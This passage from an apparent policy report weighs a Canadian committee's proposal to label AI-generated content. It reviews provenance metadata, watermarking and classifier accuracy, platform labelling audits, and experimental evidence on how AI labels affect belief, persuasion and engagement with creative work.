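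The opinion's main warning comes from Rudyard Griffiths, publisher of the news site The Hub, who criticized the Online News Act, under which Google pays $100 million to Canadian news organizations. Griffiths said the recipients had to make all their content available to Google, including articles for paying subscribers, and so lost the power to bargain over AI uses of their work. His example shows that a rule intended to help an industry can leave it more dependent on a large platform. The example is a weaker argument against labels, which involve no comparable payment or deal, although an expensive labelling requirement could still favour large companies over small ones.

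Griffiths wanted "the bare minimum of intervention", but he named competition, fairness and transparency as core principles for the committee. He had been talking mostly about how technology companies treat publishers, so he was not endorsing labels. Still, his answer suggests that someone can oppose heavy regulation without opposing disclosure. The Conservatives' position on recommendations 3 and 4 is unknown because they did not state one.

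### Do labels fit recommendation 8?

Three witnesses had advised the committee to regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the technology itself, as recommendation 8 proposes, but they differed on what should be regulated.

Kearney told members to "regulate harm" rather than "use". Recommendation 3 conflicts with her principle unless the government exempts harmless content, such as an obviously synthetic cartoon.

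Rachel Curran of Meta preferred to regulate "the use of the technology, not the technology itself". A labelling law would fit that approach, because it would regulate the publishing of AI content and leave developers free to build any model they liked. But Curran added that impersonation and fraud were already illegal and that governments only needed to enforce those laws. Enforcement would help an artist whose name appears on a counterfeit album, but it would do much less about an invented band, whose creator can mislead listeners without impersonating anyone.

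Stephanie Enders of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute advised against "horizontal" regulation (one set of AI rules for every field) and wanted existing regulators to consider AI within their own sectors. Recommendation 3 would apply "across all relevant sectors", which is close to what she opposed. Parliament could address her concern by setting a common label and letting existing bodies supervise it. The federal broadcasting regulator also oversees online streaming services, so it could cover The Velvet Sundown. Finding a supervisor for the Carney biographies would be harder, because Canada has no equivalent regulator for bookselling, only a general ban on misleading marketing that the Competition Bureau enforces.

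## Can AI-generated content be marked and detected reliably?

Whoever supervised the labels would need a way to tell whether a song, picture or book came from an AI model. In recommendation 4, the committee suggested metadata and hidden watermarks for AI-assisted content. Both depend on the company behind the AI tool to add them. If there is no mark, a platform can run a classifier, a program that looks for statistical traces of AI.

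If software finds a valid mark, the tool named in it very probably helped produce the content. The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used, which is a problem for a rule like recommendation 3 that is supposed to cover all fully AI-generated content.

### How provenance metadata works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out what software should record about a file and how other software can check the record.

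Suppose a musician has an AI tool generate an album cover. The tool writes statements about the picture, such as which program created it and when, which C2PA calls assertions. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that would be completely different if a single pixel changed. The hash ties the statements to that one picture. The tool then lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the tool usually stores inside the image file.

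If the musician then adds a title in Photoshop, Photoshop can write a second manifest that records the edit and refers to the first. Later software may delete some of the earlier statements, for example to protect someone's privacy, but it must record the deletion. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA published in January 2026, forbids deleting the list of edits or the hash.

To check the cover, an app computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It also verifies the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate (a digital identity document) comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list and was valid at the time of signing. The app can then show the viewer who signed the file and what the signer stated about it.

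C2PA lets the signer record a "digital source type", which is very close to what the committee wanted. One value is for media that a trained model produced, and another is for composites that include such media. A platform could show a different label for each. But the record can be incomplete if the editing software doesn't support it. If an illustrator used an old program to paste a generated background into a drawing, there would be no record of the AI's part.

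A valid manifest doesn't show that a picture is genuine, either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes C2PA's promoters for sometimes suggesting otherwise. According to the paper, the specification guarantees only that a checker can detect tampering with the credentials and with the parts of the file covered by the hash, which may not be the whole file. A signer can also sign a false statement. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a forger can paste the Content Credentials logo onto an image. A trustworthy visible label would therefore have to appear in the platform's own interface, outside the picture.

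### When a platform strips the metadata

Social media services usually re-encode uploads to save space, and many discard the manifest in the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that credentials are lost in screenshots and on most upload paths. The album cover would look the same afterwards, but the checking software would find no manifest and could not detect that one had ever existed.

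A platform can easily avoid this problem by reading the manifest when the file arrives and saving the result. Many already read it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told the online publication Indicator in October 2025 that platforms sometimes used the data internally without showing it to users. In those cases, the platform has successfully read the manifest but decided not to display a label.

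C2PA also offers a way to recover a lost manifest. The creator's software stores a copy in an online repository, and a checker finds it using either a hidden watermark or a fingerprint, which is a set of features computed from the picture that stays roughly the same after resizing. This works only if someone runs the repository and platforms search it.

A platform also cannot solve the problem by treating files without credentials as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would work only if nearly all content, including human work, carried them. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure does not measure the share of files with credentials. If Spotify distrusted every song without credentials, it would distrust almost every recording made before the standard existed, along with new ones by musicians who use older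 software.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built the image version of SynthID, Google's watermark. One neural network, the encoder, very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a second, the decoder, estimates whether a picture carries the watermark.

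The developers train the encoder and decoder together on a large number of pictures. Software compresses, crops, rotates or filters the marked pictures at random before they reach the decoder, and penalizes the networks for each wrong answer. The encoder must also keep the marked picture's visible difference from the original below a set limit. These aims conflict because a stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see. A mark that also carries a message, such as which model made the picture, is harder to keep both invisible and durable. Logos and drawings with large areas of flat colour are especially difficult to mark.

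To test whether people could see the mark, the team showed outside raters either the original or the marked version of a picture and asked them to point out flaws. The team counted the mark as invisible if raters found flaws about equally often in both versions. The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use the same system for all its image models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

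Sound can be marked in a similar way. When Google DeepMind introduced an audio version in 2023, it described turning the sound wave into a spectrogram (a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment), adding a mark that listeners should not be able to hear, and converting the result back into sound.

Other companies have adopted SynthID. OpenAI announced in May 2026, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, that it would add SynthID to its images alongside C2PA metadata. It used both methods because metadata can hold much more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive. In July it extended the watermark to audio. According to Indicator, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, was also integrating SynthID.

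Sharing the technology has not given the public a single place to check a file. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, surveyed the detectors available that summer and found that Google's and OpenAI's each recognized only content from their own company's tools. Meta also has its own watermark and detector. A CBC producer checking a picture of unknown origin might have to try all three, and none would identify it if it came from a fourth company.

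Marks also vary in durability. The EBU cited a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to recognize some of Meta's own images after cropping, a common edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Deliberate removal is another problem. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

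### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early scheme in 2023, and *BiMark* (2025) describes how it works. Before a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists that look random to anyone without the key. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a passage.

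The test for the watermark is a single formula:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person writing without the lists should use about γT green tokens by chance. According to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), the count in unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count, the usual measure of its spread around the average. So z is the number of standard deviations between the passage's green count and the expected count, and it is positive when the passage has more green tokens than expected.

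In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary on the green list (γ = 0.5), chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the passage has 130, z = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2, and only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high. In a 40-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens (26), z would be only 1.9, and roughly three unmarked passages in 100 would reach it. The formula treats each token as independent, so very repetitive text can produce misleading scores.

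The 2023 scheme changes how often the model uses particular words, which can slightly reduce the quality of the text. Later methods mostly avoid this. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, draws several candidates for the next token from the model in the normal way. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a random-looking number, then picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. In the version designed to preserve quality, no word becomes more likely on average. A detector with the key recomputes the numbers for the whole passage and checks whether their average is higher than expected in unmarked text.

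Anthropic began using a version of SynthID-Text in its Claude models in August 2026, and OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU, in both cases to comply with European law. How well the method works depends greatly on the length and type of text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark, and set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the unmarked answers:

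| Text | Result on the two models |
|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens | Found 39% of marked passages on both |
| Prose, 400 tokens | Found 59% and 56% |
| Computer code, full length | Barely better than guessing |

Watermarks are hard to detect in code because a program often has only one correct next word, so the watermark key cannot affect the choice. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector, and the software that Google released includes a trained one that might detect more. They could not test Gemini or Claude directly. Still, the results suggest that a text watermark would be little use for the three-sentence AI summary of a news story, which has perhaps 100 tokens. It should work much better on a fake biography of Mark Carney, provided that the seller used a model with a watermark, left most of the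 text unchanged, and published the book on a site with access to the right detector.

Anthropic currently offers its text detector only in a private preview, to organizations such as regulators, news media and researchers (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Without the key, an outsider can hardly check even whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do this for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. The test had the model write a long number and then pick one of four fruits, to see whether the choice depended on the digits just before it, as it would with a watermark.

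Ten early versions of the test found nothing. In a redesigned version, the probability of the favoured fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number for Claude Fable, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Claude Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some numbers much more often than others, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance and made the planned result inconclusive. Another company's model, which had no watermark, showed a shift of 59 points. Later evidence favours the watermark explanation, because one of the two comparison models developed a similar shift after Anthropic marked it. A Canadian regulator trying to verify a company's marking would do far better to demand access to the detector than to rely on tests like this.

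Text watermarks also cannot make the distinction that recommendation 4 asks for. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a detector can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A novelist who had Claude rework a finished manuscript could get the same result as someone who had it write the whole book.

### Detection without a mark

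Developers can build classifiers without help from AI companies. They train the software on many examples of human and AI work, and it learns which patterns are more common in each. These may be frequently used phrases or unusually predictable wording in text, or faint regularities in an image's pixels that people don't notice.

The best text classifiers are now quite accurate on ordinary AI writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 authors had published before 2022, so no chatbot could have written them. It then had three leading models write 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 imitating the authors' styles.

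| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Each of the three tools missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, 16 were on short fiction, which is a weakness because a publisher might use the tool on manuscripts. Epoch AI did not test texts that a person had edited afterwards or texts much shorter than 500 words, both of which are probably harder to classify.

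Image classifiers have a more uneven record. In April and May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five tools on 15 authentic photographs from the war between the United States and Iran. Two tools got all 15 right. The other three wrongly classified one, three and six of the photographs as AI-generated. The sample was too small to rank the tools reliably, but a news photographer would have good reason to object if such an error put an AI label on a real picture.

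Classifiers tend to become less accurate when a new model comes out, because they have learned the traces of the models in their training data. A new model may leave different traces, as Notebookcheck observed when it tested six tools on an image from Google's Nano Banana Pro. Two failed on an easy version of the image that still had a visible Gemini watermark. Developers can retrain a classifier once they have enough examples, but by then people may have been sharing the new model's pictures for weeks.

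Partly edited content is also difficult to detect, for a different reason. If someone changes only the face in a real photograph, most of the pixels still come from the camera, so most of the evidence points to a real picture. In The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), most of the detectors missed such changes. They had also accepted as real an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. This is a problem for recommendation 4, because AI-assisted work mixes human and machine contributions.

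### Small error rates at large scale

Even an accurate detector can mislabel many people's work if it checks enough of it. Suppose a hypothetical music platform receives 100,000 tracks a day, of which 10% are AI-made. Its detector catches 95% of the AI tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones.

| | AI-made | Human-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI | 9,500 | 1,800 | 11,300 |
| Not labelled | 500 | 88,200 | 88,700 |
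| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The platform would label 11,300 tracks a day as AI and miss 500 AI tracks. Of the labelled tracks, 1,800, or 16%, would be human work, even though the detector is wrong about only 2% of human music. That share depends heavily on how common AI music is. If AI tracks made up 34% of uploads, the figure Deezer reported in November 2025, only about 4% of the labels would be wrong. If they made up 1%, most of the labels would be on human work.

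A platform can reduce false alarms by making the detector more cautious, but it will then miss more AI tracks. Even a detector that does well in tests may mislabel many tracks at this scale. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but with a sample that small, its actual false-alarm rate could easily be as high as 0.6%, which would mean mislabelling 540 of the 90,000 human tracks every day. Watermark detectors have an advantage because their developers can set the false-alarm rate very low. Gowal and colleagues compared image watermarks at a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 90 mislabelled tracks a day in this example.

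The committee proposed no remedy for musicians whose work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated. It would therefore make sense for a platform to apply labels automatically when it finds a valid mark, but to ask the uploader for an explanation when only a classifier has flagged the content.

### How much content actually gets labelled

Marks help the public only if the generator adds them and the platform displays a notice. Indicator tested both steps in October 2025. Over three weeks, its journalists published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

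Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, the highest share. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

The failures had ordinary causes. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to content made on its meta.ai site, even though it helps to run C2PA. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the test that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Labelling can evidently work very well when a company marks its output and a platform looks for the mark. Recommendation 3 does not name AI developers, so it might leave marking voluntary for them.

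Indicator knew that every item it posted was AI-generated, and it was not trying to fool anyone. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, instead looked at what users would find in search results. About half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, where the sample was only 13 posts.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image systems and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them and adequate deepfake labels in only 8%. That was well before the European and Californian marking rules began to apply in August 2026, so adoption has probably risen. But later that month, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose tools generate images, video or audio, and seven appeared to have no public detector of their own. Of the other six, only one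 had a detector that recognized all the test images from the company's own tool.

Stricter enforcement could fix much of this for large companies. It would do less for openly released models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer may have included a watermark, but nothing forces users to keep it, and a new law would not remove the copies they already have. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) identifies local use of open-source tools as one of the main gaps in provenance schemes. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no verdict when it finds no mark in a file.

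## Do labels change what people believe and choose?

The committee expected labels to promote transparency, maintain public trust, support informed choice and protect the value of human work. Researchers have tested parts of each expectation, mostly with news headlines, political messages and social media posts. They have done less research on the songs, books and films that worried the committee's witnesses.

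In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to see the same item with or without a label, then compare the groups' average answers. Because the assignment is random, the label probably caused any sizeable difference. But participants see each item briefly, in a survey, and they know that researchers want their opinion of it. Many come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

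### Noticing a label

People often need the information that labels provide. Deezer (2025) commissioned a survey in which the polling firm Ipsos had 9,000 people in eight countries, including Canada, listen to three tracks and decide whether they were fully AI-generated. Deezer said 97% failed. Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported that 97% of listeners cannot distinguish AI songs from human ones, which overstates the result. If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, a listener who got two right would count as a failure, and seven out of eight people who guessed would also fail. Still, a 3% pass rate is little evidence that listeners can tell the difference.

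Canadians seem to know that they have this problem. In a Canadian Journalism Foundation survey of more than 1,500 people, half were not confident that they could tell AI-generated fake news from human work, according to CTV News' *Half of Canadians say they can't tell the difference*. The Dais (2025), a Canadian policy institute, found that a strong majority wanted the government to regulate harmful online content, and it listed labels for AI content among the most urgent demands.

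People believe clear labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an argument for a public policy, written in every case by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written the text, 31% thought AI had, and the others were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% correctly said that AI had written it. This is strong evidence that labels can make a text's origin clear to readers, although a survey page has none of the distractions of a busy social media feed.

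People may also forget where an image came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, which was sometimes labelled. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling the picture's source.

### Belief in true and false headlines

An AI label lowers belief in both true and false content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) first showed this in 1,976 Americans. Each participant saw 16 headlines styled as Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. ChatGPT had rewritten some of the headlines in each half, and the rest kept their original human wording. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them, from 1 to 6.

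Labelling the AI-written headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. People's willingness to share them fell by 0.12 points, but that drop could be due to chance. Mislabelling human-written headlines as AI-generated had about the same effect as correctly labelling AI-written ones, so a label would hurt a journalist wrongly flagged by a detector about as much as someone who had used a chatbot.

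People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. Adding a label lowered ratings by about the same amount, a drop that bad writing does not explain.

On average across the comparisons, the AI label lowered ratings by only 2.66 percentage points, whereas a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. This small effect is fairly well established for text, although some smaller studies have found no significant drop in credibility or quality. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a labelled article on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population much better than volunteers from a survey website. The label again made the article seem less accurate, but had limited effects beyond that.

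Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang reported a more worrying result in the *Journal of Science Communication*. In their experiment with 433 participants, labels reduced trust in true science posts and increased it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. The increase for false posts conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's much larger study, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone bases policy on it.

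Readers have some reason to trust AI news less. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared 100 articles that a detector had classified as AI-generated with 100 that it had classified as human-written, and found at least one invented or wrong claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. A reader with no other information would be sensible to discount the AI articles, but the label doesn't distinguish the 41 with such an error from the 59 without one.

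Altay and Gilardi asked participants how much they trusted news and journalists, and seeing labels made no detectable difference in either of their two experiments. Adena and colleagues used a practical sign of trust, whether people wanted the news outlet's newsletter, and found that average demand changed little. These results are mildly reassuring for a government that fears labels will make people cynical. They do not support the committee's hope that labels would maintain trust, but a survey lasting a few minutes could hardly detect a benefit that builds up over years.

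### Why readers assume the worst

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested what readers think "AI-generated" means. Some saw the label without an explanation. The researchers gave the others one of three definitions:

| What participants learned about the label | Effect on ratings of labelled headlines |
|---|---|
| No definition | Fell by 0.10 points |
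| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Fell by 0.08 points |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant change |
| AI improved the style of a journalist's article | No significant change |

People who were given no definition reacted almost exactly like those who thought AI had done everything. The penalty disappeared when they learned that a journalist was in charge.

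For the committee, this is probably the most useful finding in the literature. It supports separating fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content, as recommendations 3 and 4 do, but the label itself has to show the difference. If a regulator prescribed one small "AI" symbol for both, listeners would tend to assume that AI had made all of Brenda Lee's Spanish recording. A label reading "Lead vocal translated with AI" would mislead far fewer people, although it would take up more room.

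### Process labels and warnings

The committee proposed only process labels, which describe how content was made. A platform can instead warn that content may deceive people. An AI-generated lullaby and an AI-generated video of a fake bank run would both get a process label. Only the video would get a warning, and it would get one even if an editor had faked it by hand.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, with one of several labels or none. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) reports a similar test in April 2025 that asked 877 German Instagram users whether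 the events in the pictures had really happened.

The table gives changes in standard deviations (SD) so that different rating scales can be compared. A fall of 0.14 SD would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and a fall of 0.27 SD would move them to about the 39th.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, first | −0.14 SD |
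| "False" | Same | −0.23 SD |
| "Manipulated" | Same | −0.27 SD |
| Generated with AI and "could mislead people" | Same team, second | −0.34 SD |
| "AI-generated" | Pawelczyk and colleagues | −0.27 SD |
| "Misleading" | Same | −0.28 SD |

In the American study, "Manipulated" worked better than "AI-Generated". "False" also did better than "AI-Generated", but that difference could have been due to chance. The German study found practically no difference between its two labels. However, its "Misleading" label included small print saying that AI had generated the image, so the study did not compare a label about how an image was made with one that only warned that it was misleading.

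The label's wording mattered more for what people said they would do. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" had almost no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a misleading post, but the labels that did not mention AI all reduced sharing. Someone who learns that a picture is synthetic may doubt it but still share it, perhaps because it is funny.

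In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) oppose visible AI labels altogether. They argue that such labels reduce a complicated creative process to a yes or no, do not show whether content is true, stigmatize legitimate uses and encourage misplaced trust in unmarked content. They would rather have creators explain their process and have the public learn to judge information. The experiments support much of their criticism, but that does not make labels useless. A listener who wants to avoid synthetic music needs to know how a song was made, and the objection about truth does not apply in that case.

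If the government is mainly worried about misinformation, such as a faked statement by a minister, the better remedy is a warning that the statement is fake. Somebody must check the facts before a platform can display that warning. The committee did not propose a system for doing this, and a process label would not replace one.

### What happens to content without a label

When some items carry labels, people may assume that unlabelled items are genuine. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first found it with fact-checks. When some false headlines carry a "false" tag, readers become more inclined to believe the untagged ones. The effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

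Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their study mainly to look for the same effect with AI labels. Participants saw six real photographs and six AI images, and in the groups with labels, only three of the AI images had one. Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 SD, about a fifth as much as a label lowered belief. Most of the rise seemed to come from the real photographs, where more belief would be a benefit. The rise for unlabelled AI images was smaller and could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to tell whether the effect really differed between the two kinds of picture.

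Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a more clearly harmful version. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, six of each of four kinds:

| Post | How labels on AI images affected judgments |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people correctly believed it |
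| False claim, human-made image | Fewer people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Participants seem to have taken a label to mean that a claim was false, and the absence of one to mean that it was true. This helped only slightly with false claims that had AI images. People judged 84.9% of these claims correctly when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. It also made them more likely to believe false captions on real photographs.

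The team also calculated how well people could distinguish true claims from false ones overall, with a standard measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ shows how well a person distinguishes true claims from false ones. It is the share of true claims the person accepts minus the share of false claims they accept, after each share is converted to a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is better evidence that labels failed to help overall than that they did harm. The researchers also could not find enough true posts with AI images, so they wrote true captions for images that had originally accompanied false captions.

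In one group, a third of the posts were mislabeled. Some AI images had no label, and some human-made images had one. Participants still relied on the labels.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment. This is consistent with Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding if the effect exists but is small. The effect Pawelczyk and colleagues found would be only about 0.1 points on Altay and Gilardi's six-point scale, and Altay and Gilardi could not rule out an increase of up to 0.11 in their second experiment. Overall, the evidence that labels reduce belief in labelled content is good, while the evidence that they increase belief in unlabelled content is moderate for images and weak for text.

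Even a small boost matters when most of the content that needs labels lacks them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, had experts identify deepfakes on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and found that the platforms had labelled only 33% of them. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

On Pawelczyk and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, labelling an image reduced belief in it by about 0.09, while belief in unlabelled images rose by about 0.02. If those effects held on real platforms and a third of deepfakes carried labels, average belief in deepfakes would fall by nearly 0.02. It would rise only if fewer than about one deepfake in six were labelled. This rough calculation leaves out false captions on real photographs, where Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made things worse. Partial labelling could therefore still do more harm than good in a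 country where most misinformation is of that kind.

Labelling human work might make readers less likely to assume that unlabelled items are human-made, because a missing label would then mean only that the origin is unknown. In an earlier study of fact-checks, adding "verified" labels to true headlines removed the implied truth effect, in which readers believe unlabelled headlines more because others carry warnings. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label in the same way. Such a label would need reliable proof of human authorship, which existing provenance systems cannot supply for most files.

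### Labels and persuasion

Knowing that AI wrote an argument does not necessarily make it less convincing. Gallegos and colleagues measured people's support for policies before and after they read a message about them. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between messages labeled as AI-written and those without a label. The results are consistent with the label reducing the increase by up to about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total.

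The design may have favoured this result. The label described the author as an *expert* AI model, which sounds like a recommendation. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies that few people felt strongly about, such as paying college athletes. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found mixed results, including an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. That experiment compared AI labels with human labels. Under a rule like the committee's, human work would usually carry no label, so the comparison with unlabelled text is more relevant.

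Labels may be even less effective for videos. A voter can accept that a video is fake and still think a little less of the politician in it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky in which deepfake videos still influenced people despite transparency warnings.

### The penalty for honest disclosure

The committee also wanted labels to protect human work, but labels can do that only if people value AI work less once they know AI made it. In a November 2025 Pollara poll for SOCAN, the music royalty society, 87% of Canadians polled said they wanted to listen to music created by humans, not AI, SOCAN Magazine reported. SOCAN was campaigning on AI at the time, and a question like that encourages people to side with humans.

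Behaviour on TikTok suggests a more modest preference. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) analyzed posts from before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. It covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Disclosure was associated with 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. These data are valuable because they record real reactions by people who did not know they were being studied. They are less conclusive than an experiment, because creators who obey a disclosure rule may differ from those who ignore it, and their posts may have changed in other ways. However, the team's online experiments also found lower engagement, which makes the label a likely cause.

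The experiments also suggest that the penalty arose because viewers assumed the creator had made less effort and felt less of a personal connection. The penalty shrank when the creator showed signs of hard work (Carney and colleagues).

Labels may also penalise creators who used AI for only part of the work. Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School about a study by its researchers, reports that people engaged less with posts labelled either "AI-enhanced" or "AI-generated". The drop was largest for emotional content, which includes much art. Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found that the penalty vanished when AI had only assisted a journalist. News readers mostly want to know whether a story is right, whereas fans may care about the artist's effort for its own sake. If so, a careful definition of "AI-generated" would protect journalists better than musicians.

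In music, the penalty depends on what listeners expect. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which listeners heard identical recordings attributed to either a human or an AI composer. They liked human-sounding classical pieces less when they thought AI had composed them, but there was no consistent difference for electronic music. A cellist who used AI to finish a composition might therefore lose more of listeners' approval by disclosing it than an electronic producer who used AI throughout.

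Visual artists face a similar problem. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit pictures they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them. Earlier research cited in the paper found that ratings fall when people learn that a work is AI-made only after forming a first impression. Illustrators who disclose AI use thus give up some of the credit for human skill that they could get by concealing it. This penalty gives people a reason to withhold the declarations that platforms rely on.

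Artists can probably reduce the penalty by describing what they contributed. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* reviews research on human art, which has found that people understand a work better and take more interest in it when they have information about the artist's skills and thinking. A standard label would therefore harm artists like Randy Travis less if it left room to explain their contribution.

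None of this establishes that labels would raise human artists' incomes. *Beauty Is Human* contains no data on purchases or payments, and liking a TikTok video is free. To find out, a streaming service could show labels to a random half of its subscribers for several months and compare how often each half played human musicians. Deezer and its competitors already have the listening data needed for this comparison.

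## How do other countries require AI content to be labelled?

Several governments have required labels without proof that they help artists. China's rules took effect in September 2025, South Korea's in January 2026, India's in February, and the first parts of the European Union's and California's in August. The United Kingdom has so far preferred to work on best practice. China's rules come closest to the Canadian committee's recommendation 3, a visible label on everything AI makes by itself. The other rules require visible labels on less content, or accept marks that only software can read.

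### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's labelling rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its general AI law, adopted in 2024. They divide the duties between providers (companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name) and deployers (businesses, public bodies and professionals who use one).

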